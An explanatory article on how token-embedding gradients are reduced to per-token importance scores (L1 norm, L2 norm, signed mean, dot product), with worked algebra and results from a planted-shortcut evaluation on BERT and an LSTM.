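# Reducing token gradients to importance scores: L1 norm, L2 norm and mean, and how they compare in evaluations

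## Why each token gets a vector and what has to be decided

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or toxic and harmless forum comments. Most classifiers of the past decade are neural networks, and the millions of numbers inside a network do not directly show why it classified a particular review as negative. Gradient-based explanation is an old method that partly explains such a decision and takes little computation. It uses calculus to measure how sensitive the classifier's output is to each word of the input. The result is usually shown as a coloured copy of the text, with the strongest colour on the words that matter most.

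The gradient with respect to a token's embedding is a vector of up to several hundred numbers, but a heatmap colours each token according to a single score. Researchers have reduced the vector to a score by summing the absolute values of its entries (the L1 norm), taking its length (the L2 norm), averaging its entries with their signs (the signed mean), or taking its dot product with the token's embedding. Papers often cover this step in one line, though the methods can rank different tokens highest. Most direct comparisons between them date from 2018 to 2022 and concern models far smaller than today's.

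### From words to derivatives

Neural networks do arithmetic, so text has to become numbers first. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and finds each token's position in a fixed vocabulary. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) write that position as a "one-hot" vector, which has one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a table of learned numbers by this vector selects one column, which is the token's embedding, a list of d numbers.

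The model's designer chooses d. Early experiments used 10, 50 or 60, while BERT base, the smaller of the two main versions of Google's 2018 language model, uses 768. Training sets the vector's entries, along with the rest of the network, to whatever values help the predictions, and nobody assigns a meaning to individual entries.

A text of s tokens therefore enters the network as a table with s rows and d columns (*Notes on Deep Learning for NLP*, 2018). Further layers combine the rows into what *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang et al., 2021) calls higher-level representations. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and a final function turns the logits into probabilities.

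The derivative of a class score plays the part that a coefficient plays in ordinary regression. In a linear model, as Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, points out, a coefficient gives the change in the prediction for a one-unit rise in a variable, and it is also the derivative of the prediction with respect to that variable. A deep network has no such coefficients, but it does have derivatives. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this for image classifiers: close to a given image, they replaced the complicated class score S with a linear one,

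$$S(x) \approx w \cdot x + b,$$

where w is the derivative of S at that image. One run of backpropagation, the procedure that also computes the updates during training, delivers the whole of w. The approximation holds only near the input in question, and a different text gets different derivatives.

Each pixel in a grey-scale image is one number, so it gets a single derivative. A word such as "film" cannot be increased by a small amount, and *Ask the GRU* (Bansal, Belanger and McCallum, 2016) notes that the derivative with respect to a word's position in the vocabulary is not well defined. Researchers therefore differentiate with respect to the embedding, the earliest point at which a small change makes sense. Each of the embedding's d entries gets its own derivative, which is the rate at which the class score would change if that entry rose slightly and everything else stayed fixed. Together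 these d derivatives form the token gradient. For a sentence of 20 tokens, BERT base yields 20 vectors of 768 entries, or 15,360 numbers.

A slightly shifted embedding generally matches no word in the vocabulary, so the token gradient describes how the model responds to changes that nobody could make by editing the text. This is one reason to treat any score built on the gradient as an approximation.

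### The reductions and where they came from

Here, g is a token gradient with entries g₁ to g_d, and x is the embedding of the same token. The last column of the table shows each rule applied to a toy model with d = 4, where g = (3, −4, 0, 0) and x = (2, 1, 5, −1).

| Reduction | Formula | Toy result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | $\sum_j \lvert g_j \rvert$ | 7 |
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$ | 5 |
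| Signed mean | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j g_j$ | −0.25 |
| Mean of absolute values | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j \lvert g_j \rvert$ | 1.75 |
| Largest absolute value | $\max_j \lvert g_j \rvert$ | 4 |
| Dot product with the embedding | $\sum_j g_j x_j$ | 2 |

The size of a score means little by itself, because readers only compare tokens' scores computed by the same rule. The mean of absolute values is the L1 norm divided by d, the number of components in the vector. Since d is the same for every token, the two always rank tokens the same way. The signed mean and the dot product, however, have opposite signs here.

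The rule of keeping the largest absolute value came from work on images. A colour pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the derivative with the largest magnitude. They were looking for the pixels where the smallest change would move the class score most, so the direction of the change did not matter. The rule discards two of the three derivatives for each pixel, but keeping only one number per token in BERT base would discard 767 of 768.

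*Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) derives the dot product differently. To get a derivative with respect to the word itself, it continues backpropagation through the embedding table to the one-hot vector, where a single 1 marks the word's presence. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to that 1 equals the dot product of the token gradient and the embedding. The paper uses only the magnitude of this derivative, while the version now in use keeps the sign. The paper also differentiates a training loss, computed against a deliberately inverted label, rather than the class score used in later work.

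*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) gives a second justification for the dot product. It defines a word's importance as the change in the model's confidence when the word is removed. Measuring this directly requires running the model again for each word, but the dot product approximates it from a single gradient. If removing a word amounts to moving its embedding from x to zero, the linear approximation predicts that the output falls by g · x. This prediction is less accurate the further the function is from linear between x and zero, and in a deep network it may be far from linear.

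*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) takes the absolute value of each entry of the token gradient, whereas Denil and colleagues formed the dot product first and then took one absolute value per word. For sentiment classification, Li and colleagues kept all 60 entries and printed them as heatmaps with one row per word, so a reader could see that the row for "hate" in "I hate the movie" had large values. They averaged the absolute values over each word's 1,000 entries only for an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input sentence. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless credits them with the mean absolute value, or L1 norm, as a score per token. Li and colleagues acknowledged that first derivatives can miss words the model uses. A simple recurrent network, which reads the words in order,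 classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, so it must have used the first clause, but its large derivatives were on the second.

The L2 norm has two sources from 2016. Bansal and colleagues, who were recommending scientific papers, used the norm of the gradient without saying which norm, and Poerner and colleagues read it as L2. Of the two sources, only Hechtlinger justified the choice. The L2 norm of a gradient is the function's slope in its steepest direction, so the word with the largest norm is the one where a small step of fixed length could change the prediction most.

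Hechtlinger's evidence came from applying a convolutional network to film reviews. The network slides a filter over three words at a time. The top-ranked expressions included "fantastic film total", but also "ape was outstanding", in which "ape" had the largest gradient of the whole text. He attributed this to the next two words, which share a filter with "ape". That is plausible, but the gradients explain little if the reader has to guess why a word ranks highly, and hand-picked examples cannot show how often this happens.

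The signed mean came later. Bastings and colleagues found it in 2021 work by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who cited Atanasova and colleagues (2020). The mean was meant to preserve the sign, because an L2 norm is never negative and so cannot distinguish a word that supports the predicted class from one that counts against it. Averaging the raw derivatives may not recover that distinction, since the average ignores the embedding.

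### Choices that come bundled with the reduction

A paper that reports results for "gradients" has settled several further questions, and a difference between two papers may come from any of them.

One decision is which output to differentiate. Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw class scores when they generated images to maximise a class, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Bastings and colleagues mention the opposite argument, that a probability, unlike a logit, carries information about a class relative to the others. In a two-class model with one logit, the choice doesn't change the order of the tokens under a single gradient, because differentiating the probability p instead of the logit multiplies every token gradient by the same positive number, p(1 − p). With more than two classes, the gradient of the probability also depends on the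 gradients of the other classes' scores, so the order can change.

Another question is whether to multiply the gradient by the input before reducing it. Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by the matching entry of the embedding, which gives a new vector of d numbers whose sum is the dot product. The dot product therefore combines two decisions, to weight the derivatives by the embedding and to sum the results with their signs. Comparing it with the L2 norm of the plain gradient changes both at once.

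The remaining choice is whether to use one gradient or an average of many. A single gradient can fail badly where the function is flat, as it can be for a confident classifier. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so every rule in the table above returns zero, even though the output rose only because x moved from 0 to 2.

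Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information. For text they recommend embeddings of all zeros, on the ground that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, computes the gradient at each of m steps, averages the results, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

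$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here x is the concatenated embeddings of the whole text, j is one entry in x, and F is the model's output. In the flat example, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of that difference, and they advise users to check this.

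They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its type to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since published counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer four repaired versions. The dispute has limited importance for text. The original axioms treat every entry of the input as a separate feature, so each token still gets d numbers that have to be reduced. Summing them preserves completeness, unlike taking a norm.

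These choices can be combined freely. Poerner and colleagues tested eight gradient methods by crossing two reductions (L2 norm and dot product) with two outputs (logit and probability) and with single or integrated gradients.

### Telling a good ranking from a bad one

Bastings and colleagues open by explaining one BERT model's prediction in four ways. The input is a sentence from SST2, a collection of short film-review sentences with positive or negative labels. The L2 norm of the gradient ranked the token "eastwood" highest, integrated gradients ranked it in the middle, and both gradient-times-input and LIME ranked it lowest. LIME uses no gradients and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with a label could not tell from these rankings whether this sentence supports the suspicion.

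The two rankings may disagree partly because they use different definitions of importance. Gradient-times-input is signed, so the lowest score can belong to a token that pushes strongly against the prediction, and that token may also have a large gradient. But a developer who reads only the top of each list will not see this and will draw opposite conclusions from the two.

Deciding between the two requires a standard, and the literature uses faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model actually used, and plausibility is how well they agree with what people mark as important. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep such criteria separate and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a strict yes-or-no test may be impossible for any method to pass.

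An example from Poerner and colleagues shows how a word can affect a classifier's prediction without seeming relevant to a person. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in a well-known collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts from an electronics group, so a classifier trained on the collection probably learns the name as a sign of electronics. One explanation method marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not, having no reason to think a surname has anything to do with electronics. The method's answer is the useful one for finding faults in a model.

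Researchers test rankings against these standards in several ways:

- With planted cues, they add special tokens that determine the label to the training data, confirm that the model has learned them, and count how often a method ranks those tokens first.
- With masking, they delete or blank out the top-ranked tokens and measure how far the model's score drops.
- With human annotation, they compare the ranking with the words that people marked as reasons for the label.

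Only the last of these measures plausibility. Masking is meant to measure faithfulness, but as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out for images, the score may drop merely because the altered input resembles nothing in the training data. They also said that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the faults of the method from those of the model or the altered data. Planted cues avoid much of this problem because the experimenter knows the right answer beforehand. However, the results apply only to the kind of cue planted, and Bastings and colleagues, who built their comparison on such cues, caution that other shortcuts might rank the methods differently.

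## What each reduction keeps and discards

The reductions can give completely conflicting results even when every gradient is exact. Suppose a text has three tokens, A, B and C, and each embedding has four entries. The table gives each token's gradient and embedding, and the four scores computed from them.

| Token | Gradient | Embedding | L1 norm | L2 norm | Signed mean | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
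| A | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | −5 |
| B | (2, 2, −2, −2) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Order | | | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | C, B, A |

Each token ranks first under one rule and last under another. All four rankings are correct, because each rule measures the effect of a different change to the embedding.

### The change behind each score

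If a token's embedding shifts by a small vector δ, the linear approximation predicts that the output changes by

$$g \cdot \delta = \sum_j g_j \delta_j .$$

Hechtlinger's reading of the L2 norm as the steepest slope follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that g · δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂. A shift of length 1 therefore changes the output by at most ‖g‖₂, and one in the direction of g reaches that limit. For token A, this shift is (1, 0, 0, 0) and raises the output by 5. For token B, it is (½, ½, −½, −½) and raises the output by 4.

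For the L1 norm, each entry can move by up to 1, independently of the others. The best shift moves every entry the full distance in the direction of its derivative's sign, so the total gain is the sum of the derivatives' absolute values. Token B now gains 2 from each of its four entries, 8 in all, while A still gains 5 from its only useful entry. B now scores higher than A because the L1 rule lets all four entries move the full distance, whereas the L2 rule limits the length of the shift as a whole.

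*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves both results as cases of one lemma. The paper studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The attacker chooses the shift, so the effects of the separate entries add up, whereas under random noise they would partly cancel. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) gives the same two results with an error term that shrinks with the square of the shift's size. The error is therefore small for tiny shifts, but the distance from one word's embedding to another's may not be tiny.

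The L2 norm ranks tokens by their sensitivity to random noise as well as to the worst shift of fixed length, while the L1 norm has only a worst-case interpretation. If every entry of the embedding receives independent random noise with standard deviation s, the output varies, to a linear approximation, with standard deviation s‖g‖₂.

The signed mean corresponds to a fixed shift, δ = (1, 1, …, 1), which raises every entry by 1. The predicted change is the sum of the derivatives, or d times their mean. This shift would brighten every pixel of a grey-scale image, but the entries of an embedding have no assigned meaning, so there is no reason to expect that raising them all together corresponds to anything in language. Token B scores 0 because its positive and negative derivatives cancel, although a shift of length 1 in a different direction would change the output by 4.

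The dot product corresponds to the shift δ = −x, which represents removing the word. *Algorithm Descriptions*, in the documentation for the open-source explanation library Captum, motivates the product with a linear model, where each input's whole contribution is its value times its coefficient. Token A's score is −5, which predicts that removing A would raise the output by 5.

If the token is replaced by a word with embedding x′, the predicted change in the output is g · (x′ − x). This can be large even when g · x is zero and deletion is predicted to have no effect. Its size is at most ‖g‖₂ times the distance between the two embeddings. If a token has a dot product near zero but a large L2 norm, deleting it would therefore barely change the model's output, but replacing it might change the output a lot.

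Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) argue in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* that the dot product is more principled than the mean of absolute values, because it is the derivative with respect to the word's one-hot entry. But it did not always score better when they used gradients to match words in a translation with words in the source sentence. For a German-to-English transformer, the dot product of a single gradient had an error rate of 77.7 per cent, against 51.1 per cent for the mean of absolute values. When they averaged gradients over noisy copies of the input, both rules had an error rate of 36.4 per cent.

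### Rules that always agree

Multiplying every token's score by the same positive number cannot change their order, which is why the L1 norm and the mean of absolute values always agree. The same argument, again with d as the number, proves two more equivalences:

$$\sum_j g_j = d \cdot \frac{1}{d}\sum_j g_j, \qquad g \cdot x = d \cdot \frac{1}{d}\sum_j g_j x_j .$$

The sum of the derivatives gives the same token ranking as their signed mean, and the dot product of gradient and input gives the same ranking as the signed mean of gradient-times-input.

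"Mean" in a paper's methods section can therefore refer to three different scores, which rank the example tokens differently. The signed mean of the gradient ranks them A, C, B, the mean of absolute values ranks them B, A, C, and the signed mean of gradient-times-input ranks them C, B, A. To reproduce the result, a reader has to find out whether the software took absolute values and whether it first multiplied the gradient by the embedding.

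Squaring also preserves the order of non-negative scores. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, print their L2 score as a sum of squares without the square root, which doesn't change the ranking of single tokens. But squaring can change the ranking when someone averages token scores over a phrase or the pieces of a long word. If one word's two pieces have L2 norms of 5 and 1, and another's have norms of 4 and 3, the averages are 3 and 3.5, so the second word ranks higher. With squares the averages are 13 and 12.5, so the first word ranks higher. The three equivalences above still hold after averaging because they only multiply scores by a constant.

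### Cancellation in long vectors

The L1 and L2 norms are not equivalent, but each limits the other:

$$\|g\|_2 \le \|g\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2 .$$

The left half holds because squaring the sum of absolute values gives the squares g_j² plus non-negative cross terms. The right half is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, applied to the absolute values and a vector of ones. Token A is at the lower limit, with both norms equal to 5, because its gradient has a single non-zero entry. Tokens B and C are at the upper limit, where the L1 norm is √4 = 2 times the L2 norm, because all their entries have the same size. For a given L2 norm, the L1 norm is larger when the gradient is spread more evenly over its entries.

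The L1 and L2 norms must therefore rank any two tokens in the same order if the tokens' L2 norms differ by a factor of more than √d. In BERT base, d is 768 and √d is about 27.7, so few pairs are likely to differ by that much. The two norms usually give the same order for a statistical reason instead.

Suppose the entries of each token gradient behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the tokens differ only in the standard deviation σ of their entries. For large d, the norms are then close to

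$$\|g\|_1 \approx d\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}, \qquad \|g\|_2 \approx \sigma\sqrt{d} .$$

With 768 entries, the L1 norm is about 613σ and the L2 norm about 27.7σ. The standard deviation of each norm is less than 3 per cent of its value, so both rank the tokens by σ. If σ differs by 15 per cent between two tokens, both norms will almost always put them in the same order.

Under the same assumptions, the signed mean has an expected value of zero for every token and a standard deviation of σ/√d, or about 0.036σ. A token with very large derivatives is likely to land at the top or bottom of the ranking, with equal probability, because its mean is as likely to be negative as positive. In a sentence of 20 tokens where one token's σ is ten times that of the others, the signed mean ranks that token first only about 43 per cent of the time, while the L1 and L2 norms almost always do.

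This is an idealisation, because real derivatives come from shared weights and so are not independent, and their distribution may differ in shape between tokens. If a few entries dominate some gradients but not others, the L1 and L2 norms can diverge, as they do for A and B. If the derivatives tend to have the same sign, the signed mean carries some information. Still, the idealised pattern matches what Bastings and colleagues measured on BERT, where the two norms performed almost identically and the signed mean did badly.

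### Rotation and normalisation

A second weakness of the signed mean, which it shares with the L1 norm, is that it depends on the axes of the embedding space. A network often begins by multiplying the embedding by a learned matrix W. An engineer could rotate every embedding with a rotation matrix R, replace W by WRᵀ to undo the rotation, and obtain a model with exactly the same output for every text. Each token gradient g would turn into Rg. The L2 norm would not change, since

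$$\|Rg\|_2^2 = g^\top R^\top R\, g = g^\top g = \|g\|_2^2 ,$$

and neither would the dot product, because gradient and embedding rotate together. The L1 norm and the signed mean do change, as this rotation of the example shows:

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The change of axes turns the gradient of A into (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, −2.5), that of B into (0, 4, 0, 0) and that of C into (2, 0, 0, 0). The L2 norms stay at 5, 4 and 2. The L1 norms go from 5, 8 and 4 to 10, 4 and 2, so A overtakes B. The signed means go from 1.25, 0 and 1 to 1.25, 1 and 0.5, so B overtakes C. The L1 norm and the mean can therefore give different explanations for two models that classify every text alike, only because the models use different axes.

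Transformers are less free to rotate because they contain a step called LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of each token's vector from every entry and then divides by the standard deviation of the entries. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes the subtraction as a projection that removes whatever lies along the all-ones direction. That direction is special in these models because it is the one direction in which a shift has no effect. Adding the same number to every entry leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged, so the derivatives at its input must sum to zero. Their mean is therefore also exactly zero, as Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019) prove in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*.

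BERT adds a position vector and a segment vector to each word embedding and passes the sum straight into LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean. The signed mean of the gradient at the word embedding is therefore zero for every token in every text. In practice, limited numerical precision produces tiny non-zero values, so ranking tokens by signed mean at this point only ranks rounding errors. This result does not apply to every newer model. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) compares LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which rescales the vector without subtracting the mean. RMSNorm does not force the derivatives to sum to zero, so only the ordinary cancellation described above remains.

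LayerNorm also undermines the dot product. Because it divides by the standard deviation, doubling its input u leaves its output almost unchanged, so the derivative along u itself is close to zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the exact relation. With y for the normalised vector and ε for the tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\sum_j u_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_j} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(u)} \sum_j y_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j} .$$

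The factor on the right is nearly zero unless the entries of u hardly vary. In BERT, u is the sum of the word, position and segment vectors, so the dot products of these three vectors with the gradient sum to nearly zero. The word's score is then approximately the negative of the combined score of its position and segment vectors, which is hard to interpret as the word's contribution to the prediction. The linear approximation is still correct for a tiny step towards zero, but it poorly predicts the effect of reducing the word embedding all the way to zero.

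Ali and colleagues propose treating the LayerNorm divisor and the attention weights (the numbers a transformer uses to mix information between tokens) as constants during differentiation. They then compute gradient-times-input as usual. This changes the gradient itself, so a dot product from their method is a different score from one computed with an ordinary gradient.

The L2 norm avoids both problems, but it is still affected by scale. Suppose two tokens' inputs to LayerNorm point the same way, but one is half as large as the other. Their normalised vectors are almost identical, yet with the same downstream derivatives, the smaller input has a gradient twice as long. Part of a high L2 score may therefore reflect a small embedding.

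### Logits, probabilities and losses

In a classifier with a single logit, switching from the logit to the probability p does not change the ranking of tokens within a text, because it multiplies all their gradients by the same factor, p(1 − p). This factor differs between texts. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the same logit gradient produces a score 25 times smaller in the second text. Comparing scores across texts, or highlighting every token above a fixed threshold, will therefore give different results for the two outputs. Integrated gradients are affected even within one text, because p changes along the path from the baseline and the factor gives each step a different weight. Bastings and colleagues found that switching to probabilities made a clear difference only for integrated gradients.

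One of their results does not fit the rule that a common factor preserves the order. With the signed mean, the LSTM, a recurrent network without BERT's normalisation step, scored the same for logits and probabilities, as expected. For BERT, the share of planted tokens recovered differed between the two by up to 4 percentage points. Rounding errors could explain this difference. If the experimenters differentiated at BERT's word embeddings, all the signed means were zero apart from rounding, and multiplying by p(1 − p) changes the rounding. They did not test this explanation, which is inferred from BERT's design.

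With several classes, the model turns its logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides each exponential e^(z_k) by the sum of them all. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through the derivative, which for class c can be written as

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k\Big) .$$

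The gradient of the probability depends on the difference between the gradient of the class's own logit and a weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. Suppose the gradients in the three-token example belong to the logit of class c, p_c is 0.5, token A has the same gradient for every other class's logit, and B and C have no effect on the other logits. Shifting A then changes all logits by the same amount and does not change the probabilities, so A's probability gradient is zero. B and C keep a quarter of their gradients, with L2 norms of 1 and 0.5. The order changes from A, B, C to B, C, A. The order can also change with two classes if the model has a separate logit for each, since the probability then depends on the difference between the logits.

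Lerma and Lucas argue that two models with identical predictions may have very different explanations, because adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can alter the logit gradients arbitrarily. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier by adding a term that depends on one corner of a late layer. The term strongly distorted the heatmaps computed from logits but did not change those computed from probabilities.

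Lerma and Lucas generally recommend probabilities, except for methods that fail when gradients become very small. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives a matching formula for Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for images, and argues that subtracting the other classes' heatmaps removes regions that belong to those classes, but it considers the choice unsettled. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), neither probabilities nor logits were consistently better for plain gradient methods. These experiments all used images, so the algebra is the better guide for text. Probabilities, or differences between logits, are suited to explaining why the model chose one class over another.

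Some papers differentiate the training loss instead. When the predicted class is also the labelled one, the usual cross-entropy loss is −log p_c, and its gradient is the probability gradient multiplied by −1/p_c. This negative factor leaves the L1 and L2 rankings unchanged but reverses the rankings by signed mean and dot product, so a reader has to know which quantity was differentiated before interpreting a sign.

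### Signed and unsigned scores

If a classifier labels a mixed film review positive, the L1 and L2 norms cannot show that "superb" supports the label and "tedious" counts against it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) left absolute gradients out of its comparison for this reason.

However, a score's sign is useful only if it refers to something. According to *A matter of attitude* (2023), a positive raw derivative for an image pixel means that brightening the pixel would raise the class score. The paper reports that researchers usually keep the sign for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and take absolute values for the photographs of ImageNet. An embedding entry has no equivalent of brightness, so of the two signed scores, only the dot product has a sign that refers to the word's presence.

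The signed mean and the dot product can have opposite signs. Token A has a signed mean of 1.25 and a dot product of −5. Sushil and colleagues saw this in an LSTM they trained on artificial medical records to detect sepsis. Under their labelling rule, a record counted as non-septic if it ruled out infection. For one record that the model correctly classified as non-septic, the dot product was positive for "negative" and "infection" and negative for symptoms such as "altered mental status", which fits the rule. The sum of the gradient, which has the same sign as the signed mean, often had the opposite sign to the dot product for the same words. They warn that a single record proves little, but there is no algebraic reason to expect the two signs to agree in general.

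Even when the sign is meaningful, sorting by signed score can put an influential token at the bottom of the list, as may have happened to "eastwood". Sorting by dot product puts A last, although by the same estimate removing A would change the output more than removing B or C. Sun and colleagues define a word's score as the absolute value of the dot product, which gives the order A, C, B but loses the direction. A display can show both by sorting tokens by absolute value and colouring them by sign.

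The sign of the dot product may be unreliable in a transformer with LayerNorm, so an unsigned ranking may be a better start for someone looking for faults in such a model. Bastings and colleagues found the L2 norm the most useful rule for locating shortcuts in BERT. The direction of a top token's effect is easy to check afterwards by deleting the token and running the classifier again to see whether the class score rises or falls. This check doesn't rely on a linear approximation.

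## Tests with planted shortcuts

The algebra suggests that the two norms will mostly agree and that the signed mean will do badly on BERT, but it cannot show whether any of the rules finds the words a trained model relies on. Testing that requires knowing which words those are, so Bastings and colleagues planted them. They first released the experiment in 2021 and published it in December 2022 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

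Bastings and colleagues started from a known fault in BERT models trained on IMDB film reviews. When a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", the models learn to largely ignore the rest of the text. A developer who doesn't know about the ratings needs an explanation method that ranks them highest. Earlier evaluations had judged methods by human reasoning, changes in the predicted probability or simpler stand-in models, and Bastings and colleagues note that these standards led to conflicting recommendations.

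### Planting a shortcut and checking that the model uses it

The experiment used three kinds of shortcut, all built from artificial tokens such as #0 and #1:

- Single token: the text contains either #0 or #1, which gives the label.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 gives the label, but only if another special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both #0 and #1, and the one that comes first gives the label.

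The two-token shortcuts imitate the film ratings. A "3" alone does not make a review negative, and neither do "3", "out", "of" and "10" scattered over a page. In both two-token types, the planted tokens were at most 50 tokens apart.

Bastings and colleagues planted each shortcut in three two-label English datasets, which gave nine settings. SST2 has sentences of about 20 tokens, while the IMDB reviews are about ten times longer. Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments of varying length, 9 per cent of them toxic. The label of a film review depends on its dominant sentiment, whereas a single toxic phrase is enough to make a comment toxic.

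To make an artificial example, they drew a text from the dataset, inserted the planted tokens at random positions, and set the label according to the shortcut, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each dataset 20 per cent larger, so about one training text in six carried a working shortcut. Because the planted tokens were new to the vocabulary, no original text could contradict the rule. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some original texts without changing the label, so a planted token was not a sure sign of an artificial example.

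Two checks showed that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test sets where every text contained a shortcut, BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent in all nine settings, and the LSTM's was at least 99.8 per cent. Models of the same design trained only on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same tests, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts helped to predict the label.

The experimenters chose the planted label at random, so it contradicted the actual sentiment in about half of the film reviews. A model with almost perfect accuracy on the first check must therefore have followed the planted tokens even in those reviews. Bastings and colleagues also tried test texts in which the shortcut always reversed the original label, and the explanation methods performed much the same. Learning the shortcuts lowered accuracy on the unmodified test sets by an average of at most 0.6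 percentage points.

The BERT model was BERT base, which has 109 million parameters. The LSTM had about 5.5 million and read each text in both directions. Its embeddings had 300 dimensions and started from GloVe, a published collection of word vectors.

### Precision and mean rank

The experiment scored each explanation method in two ways. Precision@k is the share of the planted tokens that appear among the k highest-ranked tokens, where k is the number of planted tokens, 1 or 2. If D is the set of test texts, P(t) the planted tokens in text t, and top_k(t) the k tokens with the highest scores, then

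$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D} \frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(t) \cap P(t)\,|}{k} .$$

Mean rank measures how far down the list a reader has to go to find every planted token:

$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D} \min\{\, r : P(t) \subseteq \mathrm{top}_r(t) \,\} .$$

The best possible mean rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair. If a method ranks one planted token first and the other fifteenth, its precision for that text is 0.5 and its rank is 15. Moving the second token to third would leave the precision at 0.5 but improve the rank to 3. For signed scores, Bastings and colleagues put the tokens that most strongly supported the prediction first, so a planted token with a large score of the wrong sign ranks at the bottom.

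### BERT: near-perfect norms and a polarised mean

The table shows precision followed by mean rank, with gradients taken from the logit. The L1 and L2 norms share a column because their published results are identical.

| Setting | L1 or L2 norm | Signed mean | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.99 / 1 | 0.41 / 12 | 0.29 / 17 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.99 / 2 | 0.44 / 21 | 0.58 / 17 |
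| SST2, ordered pair | 1.00 / 2 | 0.42 / 21 | 0.31 / 24 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 / 1 | 0.41 / 132 | 0.59 / 106 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 / 2 | 0.38 / 203 | 0.35 / 214 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 / 2 | 0.41 / 206 | 0.50 / 189 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 / 1 | 0.41 / 48 | 0.41 / 33 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 / 2 | 0.45 / 70 | 0.43 / 88 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 / 2 | 0.44 / 72 | 0.47 / 69 |

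The L1 and L2 norms both reach a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings. Their lowest precision, 0.87, is for the token in context on IMDB, where the reviews are long. The mean rank there still rounds to 2, the best possible value, so the planted tokens that a norm missed were usually just below the top two.

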